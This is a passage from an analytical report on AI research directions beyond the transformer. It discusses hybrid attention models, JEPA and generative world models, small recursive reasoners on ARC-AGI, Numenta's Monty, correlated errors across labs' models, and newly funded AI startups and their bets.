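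The gains so far are much larger in efficiency than in capability. In the two controlled comparisons, hybrids scored a few points higher than transformers on most tests, but were predicted or measured to generate text six to eight times as fast after very long inputs. MiniMax goes further and argues that "the race for efficient attention is a race to save compute". Moonshot fitted scaling curves for both designs, but only on models with 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters. That range is too narrow to show whether the hybrid's lead would grow with scale, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did.

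Lower running costs can still lead to better models. If each text needs a quarter of the cache, the same chips can hold about four times as many long texts at once, and a lab can give its model more attempts during reinforcement learning. Kimi Linear also improved faster than its full-attention counterpart when Moonshot trained both on mathematics problems with identical settings. A lab far ahead in efficiency could therefore pull ahead in ability, though rivals would probably notice its lower prices first.

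Hybrids make the industry's architectures more varied, but the industry still depends on attention. Hybrids also don't change the rest of the common recipe. Moonshot, for example, still pretrains K3 on huge amounts of data and then applies reinforcement learning. If other labs adopt the same hybrid, they will share its weaknesses, as they shared the transformer's.

Some closed labs may have already built hybrid models. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 uses full attention in only a minority of its layers and limits the others to a window of recent tokens, so Google clearly values a smaller cache. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed whether their newest models are hybrids. Without Moonshot's technical report and published weights, customers would have had no reliable way to tell that K3 was a hybrid.

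## What world-model and brain-inspired research has delivered

Hybrid and diffusion models mostly change how a language model processes text. World-model researchers want AI to learn how its surroundings change, usually from video or physical measurements. Brain-inspired researchers borrow ideas from how people and animals reason and perceive. Many of these systems contain transformers, and several come from frontier labs, though both groups often present their work as an alternative to large language models.

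### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He wants machines to learn mainly by watching the world, and he thinks that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on unpredictable details. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the path of a moving object, which is predictable, with the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA converts a video into a representation, a set of numbers that summarizes the video and can leave out details such as the leaves. It then predicts the representation of whatever is missing or comes next. In LeCun's larger plan, which *VJEPA* (2026) summarizes, an agent would make such predictions at several levels of detail and over several timescales.

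V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues built at Meta, learns by filling gaps in videos. An encoder E converts the visible parts into a representation, and a predictor P guesses the representation of the hidden parts. Another encoder, Ē, sees the whole video and supplies the right answer. The training program adjusts E and P to reduce

‖P(E(visible parts), hidden positions) − Ē(whole video)‖

The double bars stand for the total absolute difference, counted only over the hidden parts.

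There is a trivial way to do this. If both encoders turned every video into the same numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the representation would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by never adjusting Ē to reduce the error. Instead, each weight in Ē slowly follows the matching weight in E:

new Ē weight = m × old Ē weight + (1 − m) × E weight

Here m is just below 1, so E and P can't quickly make their target easier to match. This method usually prevents collapse in practice, but it doesn't rule it out, because a constant output would still have zero error. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) mentions another common method, which adds a penalty when the encoder's outputs vary too little between examples or duplicate each other. A constant output doesn't vary at all, so it would get the highest penalty for low variation.

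A model that predicts representations still faces uncertainty about things that matter. If a ball could roll off either side of a table, a model that gives only one answer may predict something in between. *VJEPA* instead assigns probabilities to a range of possible futures, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, only theory and toy experiments support this idea.

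### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

To control a robot, a world model also has to predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues first trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of how the arms moved. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC.

The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The planning program looks for the action a that minimizes

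‖P(a, current state) − E(goal picture)‖

The program draws 800 random actions, predicts the representation that each would lead to, and keeps the actions whose predictions come closest to the goal. Then it draws 800 more from around the best ones, and so on for ten rounds. The arm carries out the resulting action, and the program plans again from the new camera image.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an open model that imitates recorded demonstrations, and with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator that they adapted for planning. They ran ten trials per task in each lab and tested Cosmos only in the second.

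| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC was also about 150 times as fast as Cosmos per candidate action. It evaluated 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes to evaluate 800. This supports LeCun's argument that a planner doesn't need to generate every pixel of future video frames.

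But for the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave the robot pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. They also didn't compare V-JEPA 2-AC with robot models from other frontier labs, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, so the results don't show how it ranks against the best systems.

V-JEPA 2-AC has performed poorly on harder tests. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), it completed only 24 of 120 trials across six tasks on a different robot arm, even after further training on that arm. A successor that learned from practice which intermediate goals it could reach completed 64. Without the practice it completed 26, so practice accounted for nearly all of the gain. In one task, where a cup blocked a drawer, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 3 of 20 trials,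 while the successor moved the cup first and succeeded in 12.

Other successors change the representation or the data. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organizes the representation around objects and reports 86.1% success on a robot-arm benchmark, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. On object-placement tasks, Slot-JEPA scored 76.7% and V-JEPA 2.1 scored zero. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its overall score to 58.3%, so the predictor accounted for much of its weakness. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder but trains the predictor on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations.

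World models don't always beat simple imitation. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares several world models on three small visual tasks. On a task with a cube, a program that copied recorded behavior succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the JEPA-style LeWorldModel and 80% for an improved version of it. The world models did better than imitation on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, where LeWorldModel succeeded 92% of the time and imitation 74%.

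JEPA is an alternative to predicting pixels or words, but V-JEPA 2 still uses transformers for its encoder and both of its predictors. It competes on narrow tasks in vision and robotics. On a test of predicting a cook's action one second ahead, its top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an earlier 8-billion-parameter system. It needs a separate language model to answer questions about a video. With one attached, it scored highest among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video tests in 2025, but frontier models are far larger.

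No one has shown how a JEPA would perform with a frontier budget. Assran and colleagues estimated that the simplest way to train their largest encoder would take about 60 years on a single chip, and they cut that time by a factor of 8.4. At $2 per chip-hour, the shortened run would cost about $125,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier language-model run. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average as the encoder grew from 300 million to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but this range of sizes is too narrow for a reliable forecast.

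### World models that generate images

Generative world models produce images of the future or learn enough to reconstruct them. Google DeepMind's Genie line learned from unlabeled game videos by inferring a small set of actions that could explain the change from one frame to the next. Genie 3, from August 2025, can generate a scene at 24 frames per second as a user walks through it, and keep the scene consistent for a few minutes. People can check such predictions by looking at them, which they can't easily do with a JEPA's representations. The generated worlds could also be used to train other AI systems.

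Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the Dreamer line of agents, much of it at Google. A Dreamer agent compresses each image into a compact state, learns to predict how its actions will change that state and what rewards will follow, and practices in those predicted futures. Unlike a JEPA, it also learns to reconstruct the image from the state, so it can't succeed by giving every image the same state. DreamerV3, which used a recurrent world model, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4, released in 2025, used a transformer instead and learned only from recorded play. It reached a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts, but each success took thousands of actions.

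These lines of research have done more to diversify Google DeepMind's work than to create outside challengers to it. Genie uses transformers, as language models do, and a lab that already builds frontier language models can combine the two kinds of research.

Language models can also learn how some unfamiliar environments work. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, gives a system simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard version of the test with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that version and 100% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. An agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% with an open Alibaba language model. It tried short series of actions and recorded in files the rules it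 confirmed or rejected, without updating the model's weights on the test games. These results weaken the claim that an AI needs a separately trained world model to learn how a new environment works. They are much weaker evidence about physical skills such as gripping a cup.

### Neural operators for physics

A neural operator learns to turn one continuous pattern into another, such as today's temperatures across a region into tomorrow's. In the Fourier version, a layer updates the value v at each point x by

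v_new(x) = σ(W·v(x) + F⁻¹[R·F(v)](x))

The Fourier transform F breaks the pattern into waves of different lengths. The layer multiplies the waves by learned weights R and converts them back with F⁻¹. It also applies other learned weights, W, to each point separately, and ends with σ, the simple final step of an ordinary neural-network layer. Because R applies to waves instead of grid points, the same network can work on a coarse or a fine grid. For a million points, a fast Fourier transform takes roughly 20 million steps, while full attention would compare about 500 billion pairs.

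Accelerated Understanding, a company founded by the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and the engineer Benedikt Jenik, announced a large system of this kind on August 25, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), the system uses no transformer and handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times what leading language models usually accept. Five trillion points would fill a cubic grid with about 17,000 points along each edge.

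This model is more of an outsider than V-JEPA 2 or Genie, since it has a different architecture and comes from outside the frontier labs. But a measurement at one grid point carries much less meaning than a word, and a model that accepts a huge input may not predict well from it. The launch report in AsiaOne has no accuracy scores. The founders want one model to answer physics questions about chips, weather, robots and geology, so for now their main rivals are specialized simulators. An earlier project that Anandkumar led at NVIDIA matched the accuracy of conventional weather forecasts and ran much faster. Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, also builds specialized weather models, such as GraphCast.

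### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents it as a brain-inspired alternative to language models that write out their reasoning. HRM has 27 million parameters and learned from only about 1,000 examples, yet it scored about 40% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the colored-grid test on which Pathway later tried its BDH-CQ model.

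HRM has a fast module L for details and a slow module H for planning. Given a puzzle x, it repeats these updates:

z_L ← L(z_L + z_H + x), twice

z_H ← H(z_L + z_H), once

Here z_L and z_H are the two modules' internal states. After two such cycles, the model produces an answer. An outer loop then runs the model again from where it stopped to refine that answer, up to 16 times. During training, the program corrects the model after every round of this loop.

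In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the ARC Prize team tested which parts of HRM mattered. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score is impressive for such a small model and would probably have been much lower if HRM had only memorized the public puzzles. But the hierarchy HRM is named for contributed little. When the team replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's, even though they hadn't tuned the replacement.

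The outer loop mattered much more. One refinement loop raised the score by 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the loops during training. A model trained with 16 loops but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

HRM also depended on training with the example pairs from the puzzles it was tested on, though not with their answers. When the team removed all other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. At test time, HRM receives only the new input and the puzzle's identification number, not the examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. A person or a language model can work out a new puzzle's rule from its examples without training on them first.

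HRM is not really a break with the transformer either, since each of its modules is a four-layer transformer (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*).

### Smaller and simpler reasoners

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological explanation and kept the refinement. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It holds the question x, a current answer y and some working notes z:

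z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

TRM repeats this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds, which gives its two-layer network an effective depth of up to 672 layers. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In October 2025, these scores were higher than those of several well-known language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0% and 4.9%), but lower than Grok 4's (66.7% and 16.0%).

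The largest improvement came from calculating training corrections for a full cycle in TRM, rather than for only the last steps of each round as in HRM. This raised TRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. Accuracy fell to 79.5% when the network had four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, probably because the larger network memorized its 1,000 training puzzles. TRM therefore provides no evidence yet that recursive networks improve with size as language models do, though a test with far more data might turn out differently.

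Recursion may not be necessary for these scores. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small ordinary transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like HRM and TRM, it was trained on the examples in the test puzzles, which may explain more of their shared success than any brain-inspired feature.

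BDH-CQ is the cheaper reasoning system that Live Science reported on in August 2026 in *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. Unlike the other small models, it doesn't have to train on a new puzzle's examples before attempting it. It can apply some rules well beyond those examples. After Engdahl and colleagues showed it lines that extended up to three squares, it correctly extended new ones up to eight squares in all 48 tests. Its cost advantage is less clear than the headline suggests. If Vakde's 67 cents covered all 400 public puzzles, each cost about $0.0017, including training. BDH-CQ's $0.0007 per puzzle excludes training, and it solved fewer puzzles.

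### The ARC scores at the end of 2026

Language-model systems have since scored far higher than the small models. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Year | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2025 | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 2025 | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | 2026 | 44% | 7% |
| BDH-CQ | 2026 | 29.5% | – |
| Unnamed model with 76 million parameters | 2026 | – | 36% |
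| Frieder's language-model agents | 2026 | – | 87% |
| Fields Model, the competition winner | 2026 | – | 91% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1 by December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. Frieder got a similar result without internet access on four modest chips by compressing a 176-billion-parameter language model and having several agents write and test programs for each puzzle.

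Small models have improved too. The 76-million-parameter model, which Faisal reports learned from scratch, scored more than four times as high as TRM had a year earlier. But nobody has shown that such small networks can do the broader work of a language model, so they compete on a narrow task and on cost.

These models do cost less to run on simple puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a language-model system that costs $0.25 per puzzle and is about as accurate as an earlier one that solved 77.1%. BDH-CQ costs about 1/350 as much per puzzle but solves fewer than half as many. A company with millions of easy puzzles to solve might reasonably try the cheap model first and send its failures to a better one, provided it could tell which answers were wrong.

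### Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project

HRM took fairly loose inspiration from the brain. Numenta, a company Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005, starts from a specific theory of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Hawkins thinks the neocortex's many thousands of similar columns each learn models of whole objects and then vote on what they perceive. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is building an open-source system called Monty based on this theory.

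Monty learns by moving a sensor over an object. Each module stores what it senses and where, such as a curved rim at the top of a mug and a handle at the side. To identify an object, the module keeps a list of possible objects and orientations, and each movement rules some of them out. Finding a handle, for example, rules out a bowl. Several modules can reach an answer faster by comparing their lists.

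In a 2025 study, the project's researchers tested Monty on 77 household objects. It recognized the objects, estimated their orientation, and could learn new ones one at a time without forgetting earlier ones. Ordinary neural networks tend to forget what they learned before when they train only on new material. Monty also learned with far less computation than the deep networks in the study.

Monty uses neither a transformer nor the usual method of training by gradual weight changes, so it is one of the few programs that would still be viable if both had a basic flaw. But it is a long way from competing with a frontier model. It has no language abilities, so it can't take most of the tests that frontier labs report, and the vision models in its own study were small by those labs' standards. Some researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, think brain-like AI could bring a sudden advance, but recognizing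 77 objects is too small a test to show whether Hawkins's theory could lead to one.

Numenta has put neuroscience to more immediate use by making transformers cheaper to run. Only a small share of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, and the company has used similar sparsity to run language models faster on ordinary processors. A frontier lab could adopt that idea without changing its basic approach.

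## Where labs and new companies place different bets

The frontier labs buy different chips, pursue different customers and disagree about whether to give their models away. Few of these differences would help a lab if the transformer turned out to be a dead end. Well-known researchers have left the labs and founded several companies that promise bigger departures from the shared approach, but outsiders have seen few results from them.

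### What the labs do differently

The table compares some of the labs' best-documented choices. The label in each heading shows whether they differ in approach, implementation or product.

| Lab | Chips (implementation) | Downloadable models (product) | Main business (product) | Public work on other ideas (approach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly NVIDIA | Smaller models only | ChatGPT, coding tools | Little disclosed |
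| Anthropic | Google, Amazon and NVIDIA | None | Coding and other business uses | Little disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own | Smaller models only | Search, phones, cloud services | Text diffusion, recurrent models, world models, weather |
| Meta | Mostly NVIDIA | Llama, but not the first Muse Spark | Social media | V-JEPA 2 |
| xAI | Mostly NVIDIA | Some older models | Assistant linked to X | Little disclosed |
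| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Mostly NVIDIA, limited by US export controls | Many leading models | Assistants, cloud services | Hybrid models, sparse attention |

A lab's chips can influence its approach. A design that runs slowly on one company's chips may run well on another's, so a lab like Anthropic, which uses three kinds, has more chances to notice a promising design. But all three kinds specialize in multiplying large matrices, so they all suit the transformer. A shortage of chips may have done more to encourage variety. Chinese labs have published much of the recent work on hybrid and sparse attention, perhaps because they have more to gain from saving memory and computation.

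The labs also have different data. Google pretrained Gemini 3 on audio and video as well as text and images. xAI can use public posts from X, and Meta can use those from Facebook and Instagram. These differences may give models different knowledge or abilities, but they change only the implementation if the models still learn by predicting the next token.

The labs' business strategies have not led to very different kinds of model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI and Meta all released new general-purpose models in July 2026. Meta has also moved closer to its American rivals on openness. It became known for its downloadable Llama models but kept the weights of its first Muse Spark model private in April 2026.

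Only the last column of the table concerns approaches. Google DeepMind has the widest range of public projects, and Moonshot has gone furthest in changing a flagship model, since most of Kimi K3's layers are recurrent. But a list of projects doesn't show how much computing each one gets. OpenAI and Anthropic may also be testing alternatives in secret. OpenAI did hire Noam Shazeer to lead architecture research.

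### Models that make the same mistakes

Another way to compare labs is by their models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two of them chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. The answers came from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both models were wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
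|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% figure comes only from the 71 models on Helm. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, which makes agreement by chance much rarer. Nearly all pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance.

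Some of the similarity between models has an obvious cause. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, and one was a version of the other that could also process images. The similarity is harder to explain for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

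More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the study's regression for Helm, expected agreement rises from about 60% for two models of average accuracy to 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds about five points, compared with 6.6 for sharing a company and 7.6 for sharing an architecture. The architecture labels there mostly separate families of transformers, such as Llama and Qwen, so the results don't show how much a different approach would change a model's mistakes.

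These results don't show that the labs do similar research. Wrong answers on a well-written test are not equally tempting. Suppose that each of two unrelated models picks the most tempting wrong answer 75% of the time when it makes a mistake, and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. The chance that they agree is

0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59

That is almost the HELM average, although the models share only the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and that better models may more often choose the wrong answers closest to the truth.

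The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample missed. On one of them, all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 did. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, only about eight would have chosen the most common one. The paper concludes that flaws in the test caused some of this agreement. Such flaws would make accurate models look especially alike, because those models would more often agree on a correct answer that the key marked wrong.

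Shared training data and distillation can also produce similar mistakes in models with different architectures. Labs that share an approach can produce models with different mistakes if they use different data. Correlated errors are therefore better evidence about the risks of relying on several models than about how widely the labs search.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes matched 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches, but they still had far fewer independent chances than the number of employers suggests, even though the models came from several companies.

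The same problem affects the testing of AI models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored weaker models too high because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have given the same ones. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. A lab that relies on another lab's model to check its work may therefore miss mistakes that both models make.

### Parallel discoveries in cryptography

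Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer quantum-resistant standards that the US government has adopted. These discoveries might seem to be better evidence that two labs are doing the same thing.

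The statement doesn't identify the weaknesses or say that the two companies found the same ones, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. It provides almost no evidence, then, about whether their models share an architecture or a training method. Even if both companies had found the same weakness, that would prove little, because different methods can uncover the same mathematical flaw.

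Both companies test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, which may explain the timing. Two labs with similarly capable models would be looking for the same kind of result at about the same time. The word "separately" suggests that they didn't work together, but one could still have heard a rumor of the other's success and looked harder.

The statement is more informative about how long one lab can be the only one with a new ability. It dates both discoveries to "recent months", so neither company seems to have been years ahead. But a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in cryptography, and outsiders can't tell whether either company had one without knowing the dates.

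### Six companies with other plans

Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into new AI research companies. The table lists six of the best known. The funding figures are approximate, and most come from press reports.

| Company | Best-known founder | Stated bet | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | Safe superintelligence, with no products along the way | $7–8 billion |
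| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | World models | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI | New learning algorithms and architectures | Not disclosed |
| Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | Automated manufacturing of complex physical systems | $18 billion |
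| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | Automated research | $1.2 billion |

#### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever thinks AI needs new ideas more than it needs larger versions of old ones. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, summarizes his argument from a November 2025 interview. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks more data and computing will still bring progress, but probably no more leaps like those of the past decade. He considers it a basic weakness that current models are far worse than people at generalizing, or applying what they have learned to new situations.

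In July 2026 Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), announced that it had found something to scale. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that NVIDIA made a "substantial" investment, which would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year. SSI had no product or revenue, although investors had valued it at $32 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its total funding at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from NVIDIA. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) lists earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion, which together with NVIDIA's $5 billion would make the total $8 billion.

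It isn't clear how different the company's approach is. Globes, relying on rumors and anonymous experts, describes a language model that can update its own weights as it reads a document, which would let it keep learning after training. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), a Chinese business article, instead describes a search for something completely different from today's language models. The company had published no research as of late August 2026. One of its investors said it would launch its first model that month, but news outlets had not reported a release by early December.

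#### AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence

LeCun and Silver have departed more clearly from the common approach. LeCun's AMI Labs wants to build AI around world models that predict representations instead of words. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to TechCrunch. LeCun's ideas have a longer public record than the company, including V-JEPA 2's success on simple robot tasks and its failures on harder ones. Those results show his approach can be useful, but not that it can produce a general-purpose system.

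Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without imitating human games. TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that Ineffable Intelligence had raised $1.1 billion to build a system that learns from its own experience in a similar way. The company plans to keep reinforcement learning but drop pretraining on human text.

That leaves Silver with two problems that pretraining helps to solve. Most real tasks lack the automatic score that a game's rules provide. And a system that starts with no knowledge may fail at every attempt, so it gets no reward to learn from. AlphaZero avoided the second problem because one side wins most games, however badly both sides play. Ineffable Intelligence will have to find environments that reward early progress and still teach skills useful elsewhere.

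#### Core Automation

Tworek's company, Core Automation, has the most direct plan to replace the common recipe. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. It also wants to automate as much of its own research as possible, so that small teams can do work that once needed large organizations. The Information reported in January 2026 that Tworek was looking to raise $500 million to $1 billion.

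The Decoder's launch report includes no test results. A better scaling curve would be an unusually clear target because outsiders could compare it with the transformer's. Small tests still would not settle whether the advantage would last at frontier scale.

#### Project Prometheus

Prometheus, founded by Bezos and the biotech entrepreneur Vik Bajaj, has raised much more money than the other founders' companies. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the company had raised $6.2 billion, and AsiaOne reports that it raised another $12 billion in June 2026.

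Prometheus seems to have chosen its goal before its method. In late 2024 Bajaj talked to Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, who were already building the neural operators behind Accelerated Understanding. According to an offer letter that Reuters saw, Anandkumar would have owned the new company's "scientific vision", and she and Jenik could have received a 35% stake. They chose to keep working on their own. Prometheus declined to comment for the Reuters article, which doesn't say what kind of model the company is building. It may use a new approach or apply familiar ones to factories and engineering.

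#### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, identifies all four as former AI leaders at Google. They want to build AI that solves important problems in machine learning, science and engineering, starting with tools that run experiments automatically.

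In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that the company has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He estimates that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but doesn't say how he measured productivity. The company has shared early results with a few other companies but hasn't published them.

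The company is betting on a faster way to search, which doesn't commit it to any particular kind of model. Automated experiments could test ideas that people have neglected, but they could also refine transformers more quickly, especially if the agents keep whatever does best in small tests.

### How the money compares

The six companies have raised about $29 billion in known funding since 2024. That would cover about seven months of OpenAI's computing in 2026, to which it has committed about $50 billion. Without Prometheus, the total is about $11 billion, and Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

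This comparison understates how much the new companies explore. OpenAI and Anthropic use much of their computing to serve customers, and most of their research probably improves the existing approach. A new company can put nearly all its money into an alternative. But if Google DeepMind spent 2% of a $50 billion budget on an unusual architecture, that would be $1 billion, about as much as AMI Labs has raised.

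But $1 billion doesn't pay for many large experiments. A frontier-scale training run costing $400 million would take at least a third of the money that AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence or Discovery Loop has raised, before salaries. If the run failed, the company might have enough for one more, while Safe Superintelligence and Prometheus could afford several attempts.

### Are investors widening the search?

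In theory, new companies have an economic reason to choose a different approach. In the earlier example with six labs, the first to leave the crowded approach improved its expected share of the prize. A newcomer that built another transformer would have to compete with companies that have more chips, more data and millions of customers. An unusual approach may be less likely to work, but if it did, the newcomer could sell something its rivals lack. Investors who only want a good return can therefore increase the range of approaches being tried.

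The new companies don't seem to have brought in a much wider range of people. Five of the six in the table have founders who held senior research positions at OpenAI, Google or Meta. These founders know what the labs have tried, which should save them from repeating some failures. But they also learned at the same few companies which experiments to trust. Investors can judge a founder's reputation more easily than an untested idea, so an investor who backs a well-known founder will find a failure easier to excuse. Researchers with equally unusual ideas but no such reputation probably find it much harder to raise $1 billion.

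Some investors in the new labs also supply them and compete with them. Alphabet, Google's parent, has invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop. This spreads its money across different approaches, including ideas that its own managers might not fund. The investments could also bring new ideas to Google sooner.

NVIDIA's interest differs from other investors' because it also sells chips. 余 describes its strategy of tying new labs to itself with money and computing power. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips, and Globes expects NVIDIA to recover its investment by selling the company its own. NVIDIA got a rare look at the company's secret research before investing, so its decision is some evidence that the research is promising. But it would profit from the chip sales even if the research failed, so other investors should be careful about treating its decision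 as an independent judgment. This kind of funding also favors approaches that need huge numbers of NVIDIA's chips over those that would run better on other hardware.

The Decoder notes that the new labs share the belief that real progress now depends on fundamentally new approaches. If that belief is wrong, many of them could fail together. That would be bad for investors in several of them, but it would do less harm to the wider search for approaches that work, because the existing approach would still be working. The industry needs the alternatives most if transformers stall, so it would be more worrying if the alternatives depended on an assumption that could fail along with the transformer, such as the assumption that intelligence requires very large training runs.

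Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, is an early test of whether money and experienced people lead to a different approach. Its first product, Tinker, helped customers adapt open-weight language models to their tasks. According to IT之家, NVIDIA invested in the company in March 2026, and Thinking Machines released its first model, trained on NVIDIA chips, in July.

So far, this looks more like new competition within the common approach than a departure from it. Tinker gives more researchers access to the standard methods, which could help them explore, but it depends on existing pretrained models. The case is an imperfect test, though, because two of the co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and the company might have taken more risks if they had stayed. It had also never committed to replacing the transformer as clearly as Core Automation has.

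LeCun and Silver may be less likely to return to the common approach. LeCun argued for world models for years before he had a company to fund, and Silver built his best-known systems around learning from experience. Investors who want to support a wider range of approaches could look for founders with similar records and a commitment to publish the results of a large-scale test even if it fails. Without that commitment, the next company may repeat a failed company's experiments.

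## Whether AI-assisted research widens or narrows the search

Coding agents, which write and run software on their own, make it easier to test unusual architectures, and that could widen the labs' search. But agents often propose similar ideas, and scientists who use AI seem to cluster around familiar topics.

### Cheaper experiments

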